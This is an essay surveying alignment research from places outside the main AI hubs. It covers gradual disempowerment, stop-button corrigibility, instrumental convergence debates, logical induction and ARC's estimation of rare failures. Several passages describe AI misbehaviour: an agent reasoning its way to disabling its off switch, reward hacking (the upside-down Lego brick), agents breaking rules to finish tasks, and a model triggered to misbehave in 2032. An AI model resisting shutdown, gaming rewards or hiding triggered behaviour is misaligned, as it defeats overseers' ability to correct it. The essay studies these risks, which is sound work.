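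The two sides also disagree about urgency. The critic would leave most of the work until later, because people will have time to understand a gradual problem and will have AI to help them. But if the fifth step is right, voting, protest and regulation will all be weaker by the time the problem is obvious.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that the scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise and fight over AI, and to react to what they think is coming as well as to what has happened, just as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. This makes a smooth decline less likely, though it doesn't show who would win. Strikes and protests work best while employers and governments still need people, so much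 depends on how early the opposition starts.

Kulveit and colleagues had asked for help from sociology, among other fields. Jedlička works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, in the same city.

### Who has used the argument?

The first large measurement came a year after the paper, when Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude in *Who's in Charge?*, using software that rates conversations without showing them to the researchers. They looked for signs that a user might come away with false beliefs, let the AI make moral judgements for them, or hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. In one pattern, users asked for romantic messages 50 to 100 times or more in a single conversation, and Claude supplied the exact words and advice such as waiting three or four hours before replying.

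Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, but the team could not establish why. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which matters because companies train models partly on what people approve of. A reward model the team tested sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.

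These results concern individuals, while the original argument is about institutions. Somebody who sends a love letter written by Claude has not lost any influence over the state. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection between the two, though their study doesn't test it. In their account, people who use AI will compete with people who don't before AI competes with people directly. If the users win while letting the AI's judgement replace their own, more and more important work will stop reflecting human values.

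Most other uses of gradual disempowerment are citations or modest extensions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it among the ways people could lose control of AI, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats it as close to its own account of loss of control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea to armed forces and asks for a formal framework that defines it clearly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) derives a related loss of control from the objective of an AI that tries to promote human welfare and counts human override as a penalty.

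Others have cited, extended and measured the idea, though no company has reported training a deployed model on it. An empirical study followed within a year, whereas infra-Bayesianism took almost six years to reach a working program. The absence of mathematics must have helped, and so must the authors' connections. Of the six, Kulveit was at Charles University, and Nora Ammann was both there and at ARIA, the British funder that has supported Kosoy. David Krueger was in Montreal and David Duvenaud in Toronto. Duvenaud had previously led a team at Anthropic, according to Wilbin's introduction to an August 2025 interview. The Claude study had four authors. Two were at Anthropic, and the other two, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, had also co-written the original paper, so the study is partly uptake by others and partly a continuation of the original authors' work.

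A version of the paper, called *Position*, also appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. ACS has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has also funded Kosoy.

### Games with a player you can simulate

Vojtěch Kovařík, who earned a doctorate in mathematics at Charles University, studies a more tractable question about trust. In program equilibrium, the players can read each other's code. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) considers games in which only one player can predict the other, and doing so reduces that player's payoff.

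In their example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI from a company called Bobble manage them. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble could have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox to see whether it will cooperate, and trust it only if it does. The table gives each side's gain in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

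| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice trusts it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates it first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without simulation, Bobble would probably cheat, so Alice walks away and nobody gains. With simulation, there is also an outcome in which neither side has a reason to change strategy. Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates the AI five times out of six and trusts it blindly the rest of the time. Simulating costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 if Bobble would cheat, so at a 7% chance of cheating she does equally well either way. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating. If it cheats, it gets $150,000 the one time in six that Alice doesn't check, which also averages $25,000. Alice gains $16,250 on average.

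If the programmer charged only $1,000, Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time, and Alice's average gain would rise to $23,750. Alice would still check equally often, because the frequency of her checks depends on Bobble's payoffs, which haven't changed.

Kovařík and colleagues proved that if one player can easily simulate the other, a better outcome for both becomes possible whenever lack of trust is the only obstacle. But simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two partners could build a business worth 100 to each, and one would then protect their share with a four-letter password. If the other could simulate that choice, they could learn the password and steal the money. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the business.

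The 2023 paper assumes that a simulation predicts even a player's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) drops this assumption and shows that simulation then fails to produce cooperation if the simulated player sees the other's move before acting. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers players who, before playing, together watch a simulation of their own situation, in which the simulated players do the same, and so on. This is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, so known theorems about cooperation in repeated games apply.

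Kovařík co-wrote both follow-ups, so they show his own progress rather than uptake by others. Whether this work comes from Prague is also doubtful. The publication list *Vojtech Kovarík* lists him at the Czech Technical University in Prague, but PhilPeople places him in Pittsburgh, and he wrote the 2023 paper at Carnegie Mellon University with Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. The Cooperative AI Foundation, Polaris Ventures and Jaan Tallinn's donor-advised fund funded the paper. None of the three authors was in the Bay Area or London.

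### Agents that aim for a range

Kovařík has also studied, with Christiaan van Merwijk and Ida Mattsson, the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, and ask what a formal model would need in order to test it. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, works on agents that don't pursue goals to the extreme.

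The reasoning behind this approach, according to Arb Research, is that an AI that maximises even a slightly wrong description of what people want will exploit the error, while one that aims only for a good enough result might not. In the simplest case, an agent can take an action worth 2 or one worth 8. A maximiser always takes the 8, while Heitzig's agent, given a target of 5, chooses each action half the time, for an average of 5.

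*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), which Heitzig wrote with several co-authors, extends this to tasks with many steps. The target is now a range. For every action, the agent works out the lowest and highest totals it could expect to reach afterwards. It then does the following:

1. For each action, it shifts the target range up or down until it fits within what that action can deliver, and shrinks it if it is too wide.
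2. It chooses among the actions with probabilities that make the shifted ranges average out to a range within the original target.
3. After acting, it sets a new target at the same relative position within what is now possible.

Suppose an agent's target is 4 to 6. A cautious action can deliver between 0 and 3, so its target shifts down to 1 to 3. A bold action can deliver between 5 and 15, so its target shifts up to 5 to 7. If the agent takes the bold action three times out of four, the two shifted targets average exactly 4 to 6.

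Now suppose it acts boldly, and a coin toss decides whether it can reach between 10 and 20 or only between 0 and 10. The range it was aiming for, 5 to 7, is the bottom fifth of 5 to 15, so it now aims for the bottom fifth of whichever range it gets. That is 10 to 12 if the toss goes well and 0 to 2 if it goes badly, which average 5 to 7. The agent doesn't push harder after bad luck to make up the loss, and it doesn't need to remember how it got there.

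The method also handles several measures at once, such as cost and pollution, with a target for each. For a single measure, a variant behaves like a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best.

The guarantee covers only the average. An agent with a target of 5 and actions worth 2 and 8 takes each action half the time, even if the one worth 8 is dangerous, and never gets 5. Heitzig's agent also has to work out the policy that maximises its score and the one that minimises it, to find out what scores are possible, so a developer who builds it has also built most of a maximiser.

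In 2025 Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed a goal for AI that was closer to the concerns of the Prague group. They measured human power by how well people could achieve a wide variety of possible goals, and gave extra weight to those with little power. Their AI would try to increase this measure "softly", favouring better actions without always choosing the best. This is one answer to the call for ways to measure disempowerment, though it means trusting an AI to model what everybody might want and be able to do.

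The target-seeking agents have had little uptake. Arb Research's review of around 800 links includes a short entry on the general idea of settling for enough, and no AI company has reported training a deployed model to aim for a range in this way.

### An agent that is indifferent to its stop button

In Eindhoven, Koen Holtman accepted that the agent would maximise and tried to make it safe to stop. A maximiser usually has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't earn anything more once it is off. Suppose an agent expects 100 points if it keeps running and 10 if someone presses its stop button and it shuts down properly, and there is a 30% chance that someone will press it. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73 points. If it disables the button, it loses 1 point but keeps running, for a total of 99, so it disables the button.

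In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman builds on the idea of paying the agent compensation. When someone presses the button, the agent's goal changes to shutting down, and its score gains an extra term:

extra term = expected score without a press − expected score after a press.

Here the term is 100 − 10 = 90. A stopped agent gets 10 + 90 = 100 points, the same as one that keeps running. Leaving the button alone is now worth 100 points and disabling it is still worth 99, so the agent leaves it alone. It must still shut down to earn the last 10 points, because the term is fixed when someone presses the button. If the term were 150, the agent would get 160 points by being stopped, and would try to get someone to press the button.

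An agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason to look after it. If the button's cable is in its way and going around would lose it a point, the agent will cut the cable unless its designers also reward it for keeping the button working. Holtman modelled agents that can reason about preserving their own goals. Such an agent does have a reason to protect the software behind the button, because that software includes the extra term, which is part of its goals.

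The papers that followed were his own extensions. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) replaces the button with a terminal through which people can keep correcting the agent's goals. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) instead has the agent plan in a model of the world that its designers have deliberately changed, then carry out the plan in the real world. Pressing the button does nothing in the model, though it still works in the real world. Disabling the button in the model would lose the agent a point and gain it nothing, so its best plan leaves the button alone, and no one has to calculate any compensation.

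This approach requires an agent with a separate model of the world that its designers can edit, and the extra term has to be added to an explicit score. Today's language models have neither in a form that engineers can simply rewrite, which may explain why no company has reported using either method in training. Holtman implemented his ideas himself, and in 2019 released an open-source simulator for such agents.

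Holtman worked as an independent researcher and has no co-authors on these papers, which makes him the most isolated theorist of the three. He still drew on others' work. His 2019 paper cites the 2015 paper on corrigibility by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky, and his 2020 paper cites work on causal diagrams by Everitt, Legg and two co-authors. A version of the 2020 paper appeared in the proceedings of that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. He later worked on technical standards for AI, which can reach companies through regulators and customers even if the companies' researchers haven't read his proofs.

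### Did the setting influence the choice of problem?

Potsdam's contribution is the clearest. Climate scientists often ask how to keep a system within safe limits, while many economists would ask how to get the most out of it. In 2016 Heitzig and several colleagues classified the ways a society could manage a system such as the climate to keep it in a desirable region. Applying the same idea to an AI agent's total score instead of the climate gives something close to the later target ranges.

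In Prague, Kulveit's training seems to matter more than the city. He researched phase transitions, networks and complex systems in physics before turning to AI, and *Gradual Disempowerment* lists tipping points among the main things to look for. According to MATS's *Jan Kulveit*, he was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before co-founding ACS. He therefore already had contacts near a hub when he set up a group elsewhere, and may have benefited from both the contacts and the distance.

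Kovařík's topic is close to what Oesterheld was already studying when they wrote together in Pittsburgh. Holtman's came from the 2015 paper on corrigibility. Three of its four authors were at MIRI in Berkeley, and Holtman could work on the topic in Eindhoven because they had published their work.

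## What have academic philosophers outside the hubs argued, and who answered?

Holtman wanted a safe stop button because many alignment researchers expect a capable agent to resist being switched off, whatever its goal. This expectation rests on two claims that the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom developed between 2008 and 2014. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and keeping their goals unchanged. Together these claims suggest that a superintelligent AI with a carelessly chosen goal could be an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival. In the standard example, an AI built to make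 paperclips turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips.

### Weak points in the theory

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, has both tested and defended this account, which he calls the Omohundro–Bostrom theory. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looked for weaknesses in four places:

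- Some goals refer to the agent's own mind. An AI whose final goal was to be no cleverer than a dog would not stay superintelligent for long, so that goal can't go with every level of intelligence.
- The physicist Max Tegmark has argued that a goal in everyday language may lose its meaning as an agent learns more physics. An AI that set out to get people's souls into heaven would have nothing to aim at if it concluded that there are no souls.
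- Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, may be correct. If every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these truths and act on them, intelligence and goals would not be independent.
- Human motives are messy. Many people have no clear final goal, and many don't try to become more capable.

An older LessWrong post, *AI prediction case study 5*, makes a similar point, citing people who reject high-powered careers as evidence against Omohundro. In a 2019 podcast interview, *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk*, Häggström also discussed problems with the distinction between final and instrumental goals. For instance, people who at first want money for what it buys can come to want it for itself.

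The dog example barely weakens the theory, since nobody is likely to build such an AI. Human motives are a bigger problem, because an agent without a settled final goal has none to protect. Häggström concluded that the theory was the only framework available for predicting a superintelligent AI's goals, but was tentative and needed more scrutiny.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, questioned the logic of the argument for existential risk from AI in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They reconstruct the argument from two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (orthogonality). They accept both premises but think that "intelligence" means something different in each. In their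 view, an AI beyond human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals, but orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal.

Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved Go program. If it can think only about moves on the board, it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it must think beyond the board and realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But an agent that can think this broadly could also ask whether some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled reason why it would be able to think about bribery but not about ethics.

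Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. A superintelligent AI can consider any question that a person can. But when a paperclip maximiser asks whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips. Keeping its current goal will usually lead to more paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

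Häggström allows exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips. (It might refuse if it followed functional decision theory, which Schwarz criticised partly for its advice on blackmail.)

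This is a good answer for an agent with one explicit goal. But when the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such an AI couldn't outgrow its paperclip goal, Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. This comes close to making goal stability true by definition, and we learn little from it about trained neural networks, whose goals nobody wrote down.

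Müller and Cannon's argument has a larger gap. For people to be safe, a superintelligent AI would have to reflect on its goals and also conclude that it should spare humanity. They acknowledge some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that view.

They posted the paper on LessWrong soon after publication, under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, and asked readers to find mistakes. One reader objected that most people who worry about superintelligence think it could escape human control, not that it definitely would. One author agreed that the argument might not need the stronger claim. Another reader described an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent and stay loyal to their own countries. A third gave a version of AIXI as an example of a superintelligence with a narrow, stable goal.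 The paper had already pointed out that AIXI can't reason about its goal.

A reader who believes in objective moral truths argued that an AI could know that making paperclips was wrong and make them anyway. Müller and Cannon had considered this possibility too, and they say that anyone who relies on a lack of moral motivation no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. They may be right about the logic, but the AI would be just as dangerous.

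Leonard Dung, at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, has argued that a superintelligence could have bad goals even if moral realism is true. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, also sets out a case that doesn't rely on Müller and Cannon's two premises:

1. It will be possible by 2100 to build AI that could disempower humanity.
2. Incentives and failures of coordination mean that somebody will build it.
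3. Alignment seems hard and many groups may build powerful AI, so some of it will be misaligned.
4. Disempowering humanity is useful for a wide range of misaligned goals, so such AI will try to do it.

### What would an agent with random desires do?

Dung's fourth step moves from what would be useful to an AI to what it would try to do. J. Dmitri Gallow, who worked on this question at the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy in Melbourne, thinks this step needs a separate argument. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. In *Instrumental divergence* (2024), Gallow therefore asks what a rational agent would choose if its desires were random.

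In Gallow's model, every way the world could turn out has a value to the agent. These values are independent random numbers with the same average, and each is as likely to be above that average as below it. Gallow proves that the agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but this doesn't make every first step equally likely.

Suppose the agent comes to a fork. The left branch leads to outcome A, while the right branch leads to another fork, where the agent can choose B or C. If the three values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome has a 1/3 chance of being the best. The best outcome therefore lies on the right with probability 2/3, and the agent goes right two times out of three. Small changes to the example make a large difference:

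| Right branch | Chance that the agent goes right |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses between B and C | 2/3 |
| The agent chooses among nine outcomes | 9/10 |
| A coin toss decides between B and C | 1/2 |
| B and C always have the same value | 1/2 |

An agent with unknown desires tends to keep its options open if it controls which option it gets and values the options differently. The same calculation favours keeping its present desires. If new desires would make it choose A, while its present ones leave it free to choose A or B, keeping its present desires gives it two possible outcomes instead of one. Gallow also finds a bias towards plans that leave less to chance. In one illustration with three plans, the agent picks the most predictable plan 38% of the time and the least predictable one 29% of the time.

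None of this amounts to seeking survival or power. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because playing leads to more choices. A future without people might also contain fewer choices, because agents force decisions on one another. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

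By June 2023 a draft was on LessWrong as *Instrumental Convergence?*, and one reader raised an objection that the fork illustrates. In any pair of the three plans, each is equally likely to be the better one, yet two of the three begin by going right. Similarly, nearly all the best plans could begin with "improve your technology", even if no single plan of that kind is more likely than not to beat a given rival. Gallow replied that there may be more plans of this kind, but that they also leave more to chance, and did not know which effect would be larger.

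The reader then removed chance from the example and kept the number of actions the same, so that technology only made each action ten times as strong. The answer now depends on whether similar outcomes have similar values. Suppose an agent can walk to either of two places nearby, or get a car and drive to either of two places far away. If all four values are independent, the agent is equally likely to walk or drive. If the nearby places are so alike that they have the same value, there are only three different values, and two of them belong to places that require the car, so the agent drives two times out of three.

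Two other readers said that similar worlds should have similar values, but the journal version still assumes that the values of different worlds are independent. This is a serious weakness in Gallow's case against a bias towards technology and resources, since most describable goals do value similar worlds similarly. One of the two also objected to using random goals, because developers don't pick goals at random and the only probabilities that matter are those that training produces. This objection applies equally to arguments for instrumental convergence that appeal to "most goals", and Gallow had adopted random desires as the fairest reading of those arguments.

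Other philosophers have tried to define "power" here. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five problems for machine learning researchers' formal results. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin examines what it means to "promote" a goal and argues that existing philosophical accounts don't support the dangerous version of the thesis.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is the most thorough reply to Gallow and Thorstad. Tarsney treats an agent's position as the set of results it could bring about from there, and finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But often nobody can tell which of two positions gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, if one position offers A or B and another offers C or D, neither set contains the other. This problem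 disappears for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, because a position from which it could bring about any result is at least as good as every other position, whatever its goal. The theory is therefore of little use for predicting most decisions, but it is more useful in the case people fear most, in which an AI could take control of everything.

Gallow also called for more careful empirical work on what AI systems will want. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes tests of language model agents on realistic tasks in which breaking a rule would help. The agents seldom broke the rule. Making the violation necessary or more useful changed their behaviour more than raising the stakes did, as one would expect if agents sometimes break rules to finish a task. The tests gave no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

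### Can developers just tell an agent what to do?

In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that a new kind of AI made such a catastrophe less likely. These language agents combine a language model with files of beliefs, goals and plans in ordinary English. The program records what it observes, uses the model to draw general conclusions and make a plan, and acts on the plan. Goldstein was then at the Dianoia Institute in Melbourne, and Kirk-Giannini was at Rutgers University in New Jersey.

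In "Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe," Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents, which use a language model to make plans, avoid two common ways of ending up with the wrong goal. The first is being rewarded for the wrong thing. Researchers who wanted a reinforcement learning system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn the brick upside down. A language agent can be told to put one brick on the other. The second is learning the wrong goal from training. An AI that learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys it didn't need, while a language agent can understand that keys are only a means of opening chests. They add that people can read a language agent's plans, because the plans are written in ordinary language.

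To show how this might affect the risk, they start from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimates, which assume that someone builds AI with general, human-level abilities. Each percentage also assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Smaller reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that people still want to use | 40% | 4% | 20% |
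| Misaligned AI seeks power in damaging ways | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| This grows until humanity loses power | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four steps | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The final figures differ by a factor of almost 40 because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini first take a "very substantial" reduction to mean dividing by ten, and then take it to mean halving. The calculation shows how quickly several reductions multiply, but it provides no evidence about how large each one is.

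The part of the argument about the language model itself has held up least well. The paper considers whether the model could have its own goals and secretly add them to the agent's plans. It calls this unlikely because the model doesn't know that its answers control an agent, and because any long-term scheme would have to be stored in readable memory. But developers now train language models to work as agents, often through reinforcement learning. A model can know that it is acting as an agent, and its training can reward the wrong thing before anyone gives it an instruction in English. One forum reader had asked how much of an agent's real beliefs and desires its text files would capture, and what would happen if someone attacked the underlying model.

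In another objection, the philosopher Yum argued that an AI that reliably does what it is told is also more useful to people who want to do harm. Kirk-Giannini answered that the original claim concerned only catastrophes in which people lose control of AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the objection further in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), arguing that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. They recommend good governance and AI control methods as well as alignment.

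Goldstein later moved to the University of Hong Kong, and has since written about existential risk more generally with Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne. They sort the ways humanity could survive into four: progress stalls, people ban the research, powerful AI has harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous AI. They think there is a good chance AI will compete with humans for resources, and Tarsney lists them among the writers sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals. Their view is gloomier than the 2023 paper's, but the two are compatible, since language agents could be one way to get harmless goals or easier detection.

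### Journals and forums

These authors waited months for journal publication. Müller and Cannon submitted their paper to *Ratio* in January 2021, and the journal accepted it in June and put it online in July. They thank reviewers for another journal, *Analysis*, so they had probably tried there first. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who review the unstated assumptions behind existential risk from AI in *AI going rogue?*, waited three months for acceptance. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told Transformer that three months in AI is like three years elsewhere. The delay matters little for a dispute about orthogonality, which has lasted since 2012, but more for a claim about how language agents work. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper went online in August 2023 but didn't appear in a journal issue until 2025.

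Criticism came faster on the forums than in journals, but it was less reliable. Gallow received the objection about first steps before the journal published the paper, but had to answer a reader who had seen only the abstract. Tarsney's answer came more than a year after the journal version, but gives exact definitions that others can check or reject. Writing for a journal also made some authors more careful. In the forum version of their paper on language agents, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that these agents have beliefs and desires, while in the journal draft they say only that the agents function as though they do.

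Both audiences answered the critics, and each cites the other to some extent. Gallow discusses formal work by MIRI researchers and by Alexander Turner, who studied power-seeking in reinforcement learning. The *ML Safety Newsletter* listed Gallow's paper among its top safety papers of 2023, and a LessWrong post, *A short critique of Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives"*, cites Häggström's 2019 paper. Forum writers have also made similar criticisms. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people of defending the weak claim that a clever AI could have any goal, then relying on the stronger claim that its goals are likely to be hostile.

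Journals still contain little careful work on the sceptical side, according to *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026). The paper tests three common arguments, including the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from other problems. Transformer reports that writers must earn "significant trust" from existing members before they can post directly on the Alignment Forum, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough.

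Few of these authors were isolated from the alignment community. Müller edited the 2012 journal issue that contained Bostrom's paper on orthogonality, and later ran a survey of AI experts with Bostrom. Häggström and Stuart Armstrong, an early contributor to updateless decision theory, both commented on a draft of Müller and Cannon's paper. Gallow, Goldstein, Kirk-Giannini and Sharadin all held fellowships in 2023 at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, commented on a paper by Gallow that rejects a central argument for the danger the centre was set up to reduce. The paper is clearly independent, but Gallow's training in decision theory explains that better than distance from the hubs does.

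Häggström is a better example of what distance from the hubs might offer. He thanks philosophers in Sweden for advice on the 2019 paper, and he treats moral realism as an open question both in that paper and in his reply to Müller and Cannon. The first reader to answer Müller and Cannon on LessWrong dismissed moral realism in a paragraph, then admitted to knowing little philosophy.

Müller and Cannon ask why a superintelligent AI would never revise its goals, but don't discuss the standard answer, that changing its goal would usually make it worse at achieving its current one. Bostrom gives that answer in the 2012 paper that Müller edited and that they quote, so distance from the hubs can't explain the omission.

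## Does alignment theory from the hubs fare better?

No AI company has publicly reported using any theory from Haifa, Canberra, Prague or other distant places to train a deployed model. Distance can explain this only if similar theory from the Bay Area and London did better. Three bodies of work allow a comparison: logical induction, from MIRI in Berkeley; heuristic arguments, from the Alignment Research Center, also in Berkeley; and debate, which researchers proposed at OpenAI in San Francisco and developed in London.

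The comparison is weak, mainly because it includes only three hub theories. Even if a theory from a hub had a 20% chance of reaching a deployed model and a theory from anywhere else had none, all three hub theories would still fail to reach one about half the time. Theorists also choose where to live, so if hubs attract people who already want companies to use their work, a good record there may reflect the people rather than the place. The two groups are also barely separate. MIRI paid Kosoy, Slepnev's theorem became well known through a paper from a Berkeley workshop, and nearly everyone involved reads the same forums. A comparison with distant theorists who get most of the benefits of a hub online can't show the effect of real isolation.

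### Betting on unproved mathematics

A perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2, because both follow from the axioms. *Logical Induction* (2016), by five MIRI researchers, proposed a way to avoid this requirement.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains logical induction by analogy with a stock market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell a share. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

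Suppose the reasoner prices "this digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for every digit it hasn't yet calculated. A trader who sells it one share for each of 1,000 such digits collects $200. About a tenth of the digits turn out to be 7s, so the trader pays back about $100 and keeps the rest. The trader can repeat this forever, so a logical inductor must bring its price down to about 10 cents. Its price for a statement also can't keep swinging between 40 and 60 cents, because a trader could buy low and sell high each time.

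The surprising part is that a computer can meet this standard. The construction has three steps:

1. List all the possible traders, and take more of them into account each day.
2. Combine their trades into those of one "supertrader".
3. Set prices at which the supertrader doesn't want to trade. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change.

Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that earlier writers wanted from this kind of reasoning, such as calibration and trust in one's own future beliefs. They designed logical inductors to have two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that the other ten follow.

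This is an elegant result, but it doesn't help much with a real system. Andrew Critch, one of the five people who devised the theory, wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) with David Krueger. The paper notes that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation it needs.

Others have cited and extended the theory. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and tries to adapt it to bets that nobody can settle. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Conitzer and MIRI's Abram Demski apply a similar approach to decisions rather than beliefs. Levine suggests that a program that has not yet found a proof could use logical induction to estimate whether another program will cooperate.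 This is uptake of the second grade, mostly by people who already knew the field.

### Why MIRI gave up most of its research

MIRI had far more money than any distant group. According to MIRI (2024), it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, more than ten times what Kosoy's group reported for a single year. (MIRI's total also covers engineering and outreach, so the gap in spending on theory was smaller.)

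Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus from 2013, but in 2017 it moved most of its effort to a new programme with much more engineering. By December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", because neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. Then, in 2023, MIRI made policy and communications its priorities. MIRI (2024) gave these reasons:

- Researchers' understanding of how to align an AI smarter than people was far short of what they would need, and MIRI's own progress had been small.
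- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers' median forecast for artificial general intelligence was nine years away.
- The public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected, so an international halt to AI development looked a little less unlikely.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed, writing in a footnote that research was still what MIRI could do best in the longer run, and that it should shift towards technical work that regulators could use.

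The agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to work independently. MIRI said Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown more pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. One reader asked why an organisation that wanted to pause AI wouldn't fund the research the pause was meant to allow. A staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular.

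None of these reasons involves access to AI companies or a shortage of readers. MIRI had access to companies and readers across the bay and still concluded that its theory was too slow. Kosoy, who could use the same public models, carried on, so the difference seems to be how much time people believed was left. Not everyone accepts that the research failed. In a discussion of a fundraiser by MIRI (2025), an employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI more widely. That may be true, but discussion is the lowest grade of uptake.

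### Estimating what a network will do

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) started from a different problem. If an AI system fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million random tests would almost certainly find nothing, yet a company that handles a billion requests a day should expect about one failure a day. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests in earlier years would miss the problem unless the testers thought to fake the date.

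ARC therefore wants to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights. In 2022 Paul Christiano and two colleagues proposed doing this with heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates that fall short of proof. Someone making such an argument usually treats two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

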